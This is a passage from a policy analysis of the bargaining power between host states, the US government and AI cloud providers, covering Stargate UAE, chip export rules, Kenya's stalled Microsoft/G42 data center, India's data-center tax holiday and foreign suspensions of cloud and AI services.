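| Running service | OpenAI | OpenAI, both governments | Terms for suspending it |

The UAE's position is strongest in electricity. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). On that basis, the first gigawatt would equal about 5 percent of current demand. No private company could secure this much power without the state, which could also cut the supply.

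Under the 2025 plan, G42 builds the data center and OpenAI and Oracle operate the computing cluster inside it. OpenAI's announcement gives no rental period or minimum payment, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or G42 bears the risk of weak demand. The rest of the campus had no customers in September 2025, when Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that G42 was still negotiating with Google, Microsoft and others.

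Epoch AI calls G42 the "likely" owner of the chips. It interprets reported export agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or the two together to acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Which company buys them matters because American rules now treat the two very differently.

OpenAI has not announced where it will keep its model weights. But a computer needs a model's weights in memory to run it, so if OpenAI serves ChatGPT from Abu Dhabi, at least one copy must be there. Encryption could make that copy useless to anyone who took the machines, and OpenAI could delete it remotely as long as it still had access. Neither OpenAI nor G42 has disclosed who holds the encryption keys, whether G42's staff can reach the machines, or whether OpenAI needs anyone's consent to remove the weights.

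American export law leaves the same gap. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have governed exports of model weights as well as chips. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. The US government can still restrict foreign access to a model in other ways, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

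The AI service is the hardest part of Stargate UAE for the country to replace. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, with uses in government, energy and health care. If ministries build their work around ChatGPT, they will depend on OpenAI even though an Emirati company owns the building and probably the chips.

### Investment in both directions

The UAE also promised to invest in the United States. According to The Straits Times, it agreed to cut AI ties with China and put money into Stargate's American data centers in return for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. Brett McGurk, a former American official who now advises Cisco, says in remarks on the embassy's website that such partners "reinvest dollar for dollar" in the United States. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion across the American economy, but OpenAI's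 announcement gives no amount for the Stargate investment.

Unlike in a typical concession, the obsolescing bargain can also work against the host country, because the UAE is itself a foreign investor in buildings in the United States.

Suppose the UAE has spent 40% of what it promised to invest in American data centers. If Washington holds back chips, the UAE can hold back the remaining 60%. Once it has spent the full amount, it has nothing left to withhold unless it makes a new promise. Washington can still refuse chips every year, because the UAE will keep needing newer ones. The matching investment therefore gives the UAE the most leverage in the early years.

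Each side has other ways to put pressure on the other:

- The UAE could cut power, delay permits, end its cooperation in monitoring the chips, or reopen ties with Chinese suppliers.
- The US government could refuse new chips or remove companies from its approved list.
- OpenAI could suspend the service, withhold new models or move its computing work elsewhere.

If the UAE shut down Stargate, it would mostly hurt itself and its own investors. It would idle a building, and probably chips, that its national company had paid for, and it would lose OpenAI's rent. By contrast, foreign investors had paid for the railway that Portugal seized at Delagoa Bay. Threatening a shutdown still gives the UAE some leverage, because OpenAI would lose capacity that takes time to replace.

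### From single shipments to an approved list

US policy on chips for the UAE has changed several times since late 2023, when the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close ties to Chinese technology companies. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that major Gulf projects stalled and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

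G42 sided with the United States and removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Under an agreement backed by the US and UAE governments, Microsoft can audit how G42 uses its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the number of chips the UAE could receive. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule. It unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus the same week. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* judged that G42 would get far more computing power than the rule would have allowed. TNW puts the partnership's limit at 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year.

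The chips came much more slowly. In November 2025 the United States cleared G42 to receive 35,000 systems based on Nvidia's GB300 chip. A company statement, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, says a compliance system approved under American guidelines would govern their use. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, stalled exports and the war with Iran had put Emirati plans in trouble.

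On July 10, 2026, the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gives NATO members and other allies easier access to many controlled goods. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the international export control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in the group.

The new status does not by itself free AI chips from licensing. Under the rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a shipment can go without a licence only if the final recipient and every user are on an approved list:

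- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have approval with no end date. It does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval until April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
- Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, have approval with no end date.

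Ownership matters because every user must be on the list. This table assumes that G42 stays Emirati and does not renew its approval, and that no other export restriction applies.

| Who receives the chips | Who uses them | Licence needed before April 6, 2027? | Licence needed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Oracle | OpenAI | No | No |
| Oracle | OpenAI and G42 | No | Yes |
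| An Emirati ministry | The ministry | No | No |
| An unlisted Emirati company | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

If G42's approval lapses, Stargate UAE could still grow, but Oracle or OpenAI would probably have to receive the new chips, leaving G42 with little more than the land and the buildings. The expiry applies to deliveries and transfers, so it would not by itself take away chips G42 already has.

### Whether easier licences weaken Washington's hold

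The United States gave up some control under the July rule. American officials no longer review each shipment to an approved company, and the rule sets no maximum number of chips. The approval of government agencies could also matter a great deal, because an Emirati ministry can build its own cluster with licence-free chips for as long as the rule stands, whatever happens to G42. Leber and his colleagues consider it unclear what the United States got in return.

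However, the July rule strengthened American control over G42. It gave the company only 270 days of access, while Epoch AI estimates that each pair of buildings takes about a year and a half to finish. To keep expanding, G42 has to start buildings before it knows whether it will be able to fill them with chips. This exposes it to hold-up, because the US government can ask for more once the buildings are in place.

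It may already be working that way. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to secure chips beyond April. G42 had made no decision and did not comment on the talks. Its existing American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, don't own a majority.

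Nobody outside the US government knows how much G42 would have to sell. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule does not define what it means for the companies to "become US companies." An American majority shareholder might be enough, or G42 might have to move its headquarters. The vagueness helps the US government, which can decide later whether G42 has done enough.

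The United States, where the technology comes from, is pressing the Emirati company G42 to accept foreign owners. Spain made the opposite demand of ITT, requiring the company to transfer most of its shares to Spaniards before its telephone contract ended. If G42 sold a majority stake to American investors, a later Emirati seizure would also become a dispute with those investors, and the US government could choose to protect them.

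Selling a majority stake to American owners would make the US less likely to refuse chip exports, but it would not rule out a refusal. Morgan Lewis notes that a place on the approved list does not override American restrictions on how buyers use the chips, and the US government could rewrite the list. TNW overstates the case when it argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that never needs renewing.

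Washington is also increasingly able to see how the UAE uses the chips. In early 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials check who had access to its clusters. He called the system voluntary. The embassy describes a pilot version that uses cryptography to track every job and checks users in real time. The system's promoters have not published test results, so how much it would catch is uncertain.

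That information is useful in practice because the November 2026 rule requires data centers that serve Chinese companies to have a licence, even if their chips arrived lawfully years earlier. Centers already serving Chinese companies when the rule took effect had 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which could reverse the UAE's July promotion.

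Easier licences have weakened Washington's control over how many chips reach the UAE but strengthened its control over who owns and uses them. The main exception is the government agencies' open-ended approval.

### What the war with Iran changed

The war that began in February 2026 turned data centers into military targets. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that American troops use.

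The UAE was revising its plans for the campus in response to the attacks, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering underground halls, air defenses, backup power and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Two people expected work on the first gigawatt of capacity to continue in Abu Dhabi with extra protection. G42 said only that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review.

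Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) ("Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war") reports that state-backed companies in the UAE took measures to protect workers at the height of the war and kept building.

The war's effect on the contracts is much harder to establish. Reuters could not determine how the redesign would affect costs or timing, and neither G42 nor OpenAI has announced changes to their agreement. It is therefore unclear who pays for air defenses, who bears the loss if a missile destroys the chips, and whether OpenAI owes rent while a damaged building is out of use. A railway concession could leave such questions to a general war clause, but they are more urgent at Stargate, where a single strike could destroy equipment worth billions of dollars.

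The war made the UAE's data centers more dangerous to own, but it also improved the country's access to chips. The UAE got its better export status partly because it was a useful ally. In the July rule, the US government praised the UAE for advancing American interests in the campaign against Iran. TNW notes a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoun had approached the White House directly after the war began.

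Before the war, Steven A. Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" for Gulf states. He argued that Washington would defend countries on which its leading technology companies relied. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* describes this argument as untested. The war partly tested it. American data centers did not deter Iran and may have attracted attacks. The United States rewarded the UAE afterwards, but nobody can tell how much less it would have done for a country without the data centers.

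### Foreign law in Saudi data centers

Saudi Arabia has proposed to settle in advance whose law applies inside a foreign data center. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, with separate rules for different users:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would keep its own data under its own law, much as it does in an embassy.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the data center, and the law of a foreign country would apply under an agreement between that country and Saudi Arabia.
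- In a virtual hub, a provider would host its customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country. That country's courts could issue orders about the data, and Saudi courts would help to carry them out.

The consultation closed in May 2025, and any final law could differ from the draft.

Portugal had tried to keep the Delagoa Bay dispute in its own courts. The Saudi draft would give up part of that control at the start to attract customers who don't want Saudi authorities to have access to their data.

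A promise about jurisdiction depends on the state's willingness to keep it. Saudi Arabia could repeal the law, and it would still control the ground, the power supply and the roads to the building. An agreement between two governments would offer more protection, because breaking it would start a dispute with another state. A customer could also encrypt its data and keep the keys abroad, which would stop others from reading the data but wouldn't stop the service from being shut down.

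Foreign law would not get Saudi Arabia chips either. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and in September 2026 was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Without the UAE's export status or a similar approved list, Humain depends more on individual American decisions. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the model for other Gulf countries, so Saudi companies may eventually face the same choice about American ownership as G42.

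### Which side needs the other more

The first argument that these deals tie the UAE to American technology is that it lacks alternatives. G42 approached AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but those companies are also American, so this would not reduce its dependence on Washington. The UAE has also publicly given up the right to deal with companies from other countries, the kind of protection China kept in its agreement with RCA. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," its ambassador says on the embassy's website.

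Chips also become obsolete faster than the railways and telephone exchanges that states took over in the past. Epoch AI's projections imply that each megawatt Stargate adds after the first 200 will provide about 75 percent more computing power than each of the first 200. If deliveries stopped, the UAE could keep using the chips it had, but it would soon fall behind.

The counterargument is that the United States wants the Gulf's money and electricity badly enough to keep relaxing its terms. In late 2023 the UAE could not get Nvidia's best chips, and by July 2026 its armed forces could receive them without a licence. Lawfare notes that American chipmakers want new markets and American AI companies want power and capital, so both have reason to lobby for the UAE in Washington. The UAE also gained when American officials saw that the Biden administration's restrictions had pushed Gulf states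 toward Chinese suppliers.

Some critics think the UAE also gained influence through the Trump family's finances. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* alleges that people and companies linked to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in the family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration, and counts at least ten later policies that benefited the UAE. Helberg denied that the investment had won the UAE chips it could not otherwise have had, and no investigation has found improper conduct. The timing alone is weak evidence of influence, because the administration had also promised to sell more American AI abroad and had military reasons to help the UAE.

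The two cases can be reconciled, because the UAE's influence has mostly affected how many chips it gets, while American influence has affected who controls them. G42 won access to far more chips, but it gave up its Chinese suppliers, agreed to American monitoring and may give up majority ownership. The United States will probably have the stronger position over the next few years, since the UAE has already removed Huawei's equipment and most of Stargate's chips have yet to arrive. China might still offer an alternative, but it is also considering export controls on its own models and chips, according to TNW.

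## State guarantees and tax holidays for data centers in Kenya and India

G42, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE, also agreed in 2024 to build a data center in Kenya for Microsoft. The project stalled after the companies asked the Kenyan government to pay for a set amount of computing capacity every year, much as Maharashtra had promised to pay for Dabhol's electricity. In its 2026 budget, India promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 but left them to find their own customers.

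### What Microsoft and G42 announced

The companies announced the project in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. G42 said it would arrange an initial $1 billion for a package that included the data center, training, research on Swahili-language AI and better internet connections. G42 and its partners would build the data center at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 60 miles northwest of Nairobi, and it would run Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

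Zawya reported that the first phase would have a capacity of 100 megawatts. Tolomia (2026), in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*, puts the long-term target at 1 gigawatt. The announced $1 billion would have paid for only a small fraction of that capacity. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre* cites construction costs of more than $20 million a megawatt for AI data centers. At that price, the first phase would cost more than $2 billion and the full gigawatt more than $20 billion.

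The two companies and Kenya's technology ministry planned to sign only a letter of intent during the visit. The data center would open within 24 months of later "definitive agreements." Kenya said it would use the center for government services and adopt a "cloud-first" policy that encouraged public bodies to move to the cloud. It also agreed that data from other countries could stay under those countries' laws, as Saudi Arabia later proposed for its own data centers. But the announcement did not include the amount of capacity Kenya would buy.

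### Why the talks stalled

*Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (Bloomberg Law, May 11, 2026) reported that Microsoft and G42 had asked Kenya to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity each year. The talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, according to unnamed people familiar with them. Both companies declined to comment.

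John Tanui, the senior civil servant in charge of technology policy, confirmed much of this on the record. "There are some guarantees that the government cannot give," he said in Mwanaspoti. He explained that customers pay for cloud services as they use them. He added that Microsoft wanted the center to serve all of East Africa, and that Kenya cannot decide what other countries buy. He also said the talks were continuing.

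In allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), Sandy Okoth, a director at the state investment agency Invest Kenya, said G42 had wanted state-backed guarantees for the full expansion to a gigawatt. Those guarantees would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment."

The companies therefore almost certainly did ask for a payment commitment. Nobody has published the amount, price or length they wanted, and only the Kenyan side has explained its position publicly. The companies may have wanted a commitment because demand was small compared with the planned capacity. allAfrica cites a 2025 industry estimate that all the data centers operating in East Africa used just 30 megawatts, and the first phase alone would have had more than three times that capacity. The companies therefore had good reason to worry about finding customers,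 and Kenya had the same reason not to promise to pay for the capacity.

Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) adds that the technology ministry proposed in 2025 that the treasury release funding for the project, but the treasury did not approve it. By August 2025, officials and Microsoft executives knew the center would not open by its target date of May 2026.

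#### Was electricity the real problem?

Ruto gave a different explanation in a Nairobi speech reported by Semafor, saying that running the data center would mean cutting off electricity to half of Kenya. At its full capacity of one gigawatt, the data center would use a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, or 43 percent of the 2,300 megawatts he had previously cited. But the first phase needed only 100 megawatts, about 3 percent of installed capacity.

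Even 100 megawatts might have been hard to supply in the evening, and a data center needs electricity around the clock. *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (Kimani, 2026) reports that Ruto spoke in November 2025 of daily power cuts between 5 and 10 p.m. Ruto also had a political reason to stress the shortage, because he was using the project to argue for a $38 billion program of energy and other infrastructure.

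The electricity shortage is a convincing reason not to build a gigawatt soon, but the payment dispute better explains why the first phase did not start. The two problems are connected if, as Okoth said, the companies wanted guarantees for the whole expansion, because Kenya would then have had to find both the electricity and the customers for a gigawatt.

Okoth said the government offered policy changes instead of guarantees. Cheaper off-peak electricity would encourage heavy users to avoid the evening, and new rules would let companies buy power directly from private producers over the state's transmission lines. Both could make a data center cheaper to supply without requiring the treasury to pay for unused computers.

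#### Where the project stands

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, denied that the government had suspended the project and said it "continues to move forward," according to KBC's *Kenya clarifies status of $1 billion microsoft-G42 data centre project*. There is little sign of progress. The developers had not broken ground by September 2025, and in August 2026 Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) still described a flagship Kenyan project as suspended. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. Microsoft's new regional head has a background in government relations. Tolomia reports that a smaller, 60-megawatt center with a local developer, EcoCloud, was still under discussion in May.

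Vernon's theory predicts generous terms before construction, and Microsoft had other places to invest. In April 2026 it announced $329 million for its cloud services in South Africa. But Kenya had alternatives to Microsoft too. Oracle plans to open a cloud region in Nairobi in a data center run by the local company iXAfrica. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reports that it was moving closer to launch in November. Tanui said that for Oracle and other data centers already in the country, the government had only needed to provide power, connectivity and security.

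Oracle's project suggests that Kenya could get cloud services without guaranteeing demand, at least on a smaller scale. It does not prove that Microsoft could have managed without a commitment, because a company that uses space in a local operator's building takes less risk than one that needs a new campus at a geothermal field.

### What an unused commitment costs

Suppose a state commits to buy 100 megawatts of computing capacity for ten years at $10 million per megawatt per year, including chips and electricity. These figures are invented and are not the terms Kenya discussed. The state owes $1 billion a year. If its ministries use only 40 megawatts, it pays $600 million a year for unused capacity, or $6 billion over the contract, and each megawatt it uses effectively costs $25 million a year.

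If the market price of computing halves to $5 million per megawatt, the state still owes $1 billion a year, even though it could buy the 40 megawatts it needs elsewhere for $200 million. It may be able to reduce the loss by renting out the unused 60 megawatts.

| Million dollars a year | Market price unchanged | Market price halves |
|---|---|---|
| State pays under the contract | 1,000 | 1,000 |
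| Market price of the 40 megawatts it uses | 400 | 200 |
| Extra cost if it can't resell the other 60 | 600 | 800 |
| Extra cost if it resells all 60 at the market price | 0 | 500 |

Reselling solves the whole problem only while the price holds. After the price halves, the state loses $500 million a year even if every megawatt is in use, because it pays $5 million a year above the new price for each of the 100 megawatts.

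A fall of this size is quite plausible. Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE imply that the investment needed for a given amount of computing will fall by 43 percent in little more than a year. New supply could also lower prices in Africa, where an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, compared with a global average of $7.32, according to a price tracker cited by allAfrica. If a large new data center brought African prices down to the global average, they would fall by 46 percent.

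The case for a commitment depends on growth in the state's use. If use rose by 10 megawatts a year, the state would need the full 100 by the seventh year, and the unused capacity would cost a total of $2.1 billion instead of $6 billion. The state would also gain if computing became scarce and the market price rose above $10 million. But growth would help much less if the provider could keep supplying the same chips for ten years, because the state would be growing into increasingly outdated equipment.

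The parties could instead agree to adjust the price to the market every two years. If the market price then halved, the yearly bill would fall to $500 million and the cost of the unused part to $300 million. The data center's owners and lenders would bear the loss, so they would probably charge more at the start or refuse to build.

The state could also promise to buy only 30 megawatts. If it bought another 10 at the market price, its total bill after the price halved would be $350 million a year instead of $1 billion. The provider would have to find other customers for the remaining 60 megawatts.

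A capacity commitment is also worse for the treasury than the 5 percent guarantee on India's early railways, because the railway companies at first had to repay what the state paid them under the guarantee. A state that pays for idle computers has no claim on the provider's later profits unless the contract includes one.

### India's tax holiday to 2047

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed the tax holiday on February 1, 2026, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Exemption from Minimum Alternate Tax (MAT) to All Non-Residents* (2026). It became law in the Finance Act 2026, as TaxGuru explains. The exemption lasts 21 years, from the 2026–27 tax year through the one ending March 31, 2047.

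India can tax income that arises in the country or that its law treats as arising there. A foreign company that used servers in Mumbai to serve a customer in Germany might therefore owe Indian tax on the profit. The exemption removes this risk for income from customers abroad. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* notes that the exemption does not cover services to customers in India.

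ELP's *Budget Buzz Data Center* (2026), a law firm's note on the original proposal, and International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*, on the final act, describe these main conditions:

- The central government must approve the foreign company by name.
- The foreign company may not own or operate any of the data center's physical infrastructure.
- An Indian company must own and operate the center, which also needs the central government's approval.
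- The foreign company must sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller.

The reseller keeps domestic sales within the reach of Indian tax, according to the government's Press Information Bureau.

The Indian company that owns the data center can belong to the same corporate group as the foreign company. For such cases, the budget offered a safe harbour under which tax officials accept, without dispute, a profit margin of 15 percent on the Indian company's costs.

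Suppose an Indian subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a data center and charges its foreign parent $115 million. The parent earns $200 million from customers outside India and has no other costs.

| Million dollars a year | Indian subsidiary | Foreign parent |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 115 | 200 |
| Costs | 100 | 115 |
| Profit | 15 | 85 |
| Indian tax treatment | Taxable | Exempt until March 2047 |

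At a hypothetical tax rate of 25 percent, India would collect $3.75 million from the subsidiary and give up to $21.25 million in tax from the parent. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the company might have served those customers from another country if India had tried to tax the profit.

If the parent's sales fell by half to $100 million, it would lose $15 million a year, but India would still collect its $3.75 million as long as the parent kept paying its subsidiary. An empty data center costs India's treasury nothing under this arrangement, whereas Kenya would have had to pay for one under a capacity commitment. However, a tax exemption on profits does little for an investor whose main worry is having no customers. It suits companies that already have customers around the world.

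#### How much the promise is worth

The ownership rule affects who would lose most in a later dispute. If an independent Indian company builds the center, its money is tied up in India, while the foreign cloud provider can leave when its contract ends. If the provider's Indian subsidiary builds it, the foreign group has money at risk in a company governed by Indian law. India could then argue, as Portugal did at Delagoa Bay, that the dispute belongs in its own courts.

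The fixed end date should discourage investment less than a similar date would for a railway. Companies replace chips every few years, so the date would affect only the last few purchases before 2047. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so a company planning either in the early 2040s would have to guess what taxes it would face for most of the asset's life.

The tax holiday is also part of an ordinary statute, which a later parliament can repeal. Even without repealing it, India could make a data center unprofitable, for example by raising electricity prices. Argentina's railway companies lost much of their profit in a similar way, long before their tax privileges ended in 1947.

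India has so far moved to ease the terms. PRS Legislative Research's *Summary Taxation Bill 2026* describes a second tax bill in 2026 that proposed to drop the requirement that the government approve each foreign company, along with one of the conditions on the data center. Trilegal (2026), an Indian law firm, lists the changes for foreign data center customers among the key amendments in international taxation. Companies could then rely on the exemption without individual approval, but the government would lose a chance to demand something in return.

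## Suspension of cloud services from abroad, 2025–2026

Under India's tax holiday, an Indian company must own and run the data center, but the foreign provider can still suspend a customer from abroad. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended service to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy this way because of European sanctions, then restored it within days of a lawsuit. Earlier that year, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Governments and customers have since tried to protect themselves through contracts, local hosting, new laws and new suppliers, but most of these measures leave them dependent on someone else.

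### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. WorldECR (2025) reports that the European Union included Nayara in its 18th package of sanctions against Russia on July 18, 2025, mainly because of this stake. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, including employees' email and Teams, which they used for meetings and messages.

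The sanctions came from the European Union, which was neither Microsoft's home state nor the host state. Nayara argued that nothing in Indian or American law justified the suspension, and blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. But Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe, so it had good reason to be cautious about European law even when serving a customer in India.

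On July 28 Nayara announced that it had sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to tools it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara filed under India's arbitration law, which lets a court order temporary measures while the parties go to arbitration. In the meantime it turned to the Indian company Rediff for email, as Outlook Business's *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* describes.

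The judge called on Microsoft to respond that same day. Two days later, before the scheduled hearing, Microsoft restored the services and Nayara withdrew its petition. Nayara claimed the court had decided in its favor, but the judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the contract. In *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*, Yadav (2025) quotes the judge as saying he saw no reason to keep the case pending once the services were back. He left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred.

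A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was committed to its customers in India and was discussing the matter with European officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. The statement doesn't show whether Microsoft restored services because it had changed its reading of the sanctions or simply because it wanted to avoid an injunction.

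The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara had sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. The court could therefore enforce an order against a company in India. A customer in a small country where Microsoft has no subsidiary would have much less leverage.

Nayara also had to cut production at its refinery. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the loss of email was probably not the main cause. Restoring Microsoft's services did not solve the storage or shipping problems.

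### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. The order barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

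Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft says it stayed in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's account being disconnected. According to Satariano and Smialek (2025), the company said it made the decision in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy.

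Microsoft later apologized to a committee of the British Parliament for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode and asked to correct the record. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company's position is that the court decided who had access.

These accounts differ mainly over who decided to disconnect Khan. Everyone agrees that he lost his account after the sanctions, and Microsoft's denial doesn't contradict this because it concerns services to the court as an institution. Even if the court made the decision, it did so while an American order barred Microsoft from serving the court's prosecutor.

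### What stops and what keeps working

A provider's power to interrupt a service depends mostly on whether the customer has to connect to the provider's systems to use it.

| What the customer uses | What the provider can stop from abroad | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Email and office accounts | Sign-in, and with it mail and stored files | Copies on the customer's own machines |
| Rented servers | Access to the servers and their data | Backups elsewhere, if the customer has machines to run them |
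| Software on the customer's machines | Updates, support and sometimes licence renewals | The installed version, at least for a time |
| A hosted AI model | All use of the model | Saved answers and other companies' models |
| An open-weight model on the customer's machines | New versions | The version already downloaded |

Losing a cloud account does immediate harm, while the harm from losing software updates grows as security flaws accumulate and newer programs stop working with the old ones. Spain depended on ITT for parts and advice long after buying the telephone network from the company, but ITT could not switch off an exchange in Madrid from New York.

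A customer can avoid the most abrupt kind of interruption by running a model on its own machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that small language models can run on ordinary computers, while large ones need powerful servers. But a closed model's owner has to agree before anyone else can run it.

### Export controls on the use of a model

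Having a hosted model running nearby did not protect customers' access when the American order of June 2026 targeted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the models from "all users in all regions," according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A European customer using a European data center therefore lost them too.

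The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds as a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the requirement covered foreigners from every country, whatever they used the models for.

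It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers. A control on the weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary users. To restrict those users, the government had to treat access itself as an export.

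The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. The government's best argument was probably the narrower one that export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this could include some model output, such as material for a cyberattack.

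That argument depends on how dangerous the models' answers were, which the two sides disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

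One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks after the dispute began, and that Fable 5 became available again on July 1. The lawsuit may therefore end as Nayara's did, without a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful.

American organizations regained access first. On June 26 the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic said the government had approved it for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign customers had to wait for a settlement they had no part in. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept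 the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

Washington could also influence access without an order. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Promises to go to court

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise gives customers a well-funded ally with good lawyers, but it keeps the service running only if a court blocks the order quickly. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but still disabled its models the same day.

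Suppose a hospital group pays a provider $5 million a year and loses $1 million for every day it cannot access its records. The provider goes to court and wins after 30 days. By then the hospitals have lost $30 million, and a contract that limits compensation to one year's fees would pay them at most $5 million. If the contract also excuses interruptions caused by government orders, the hospitals would get nothing.

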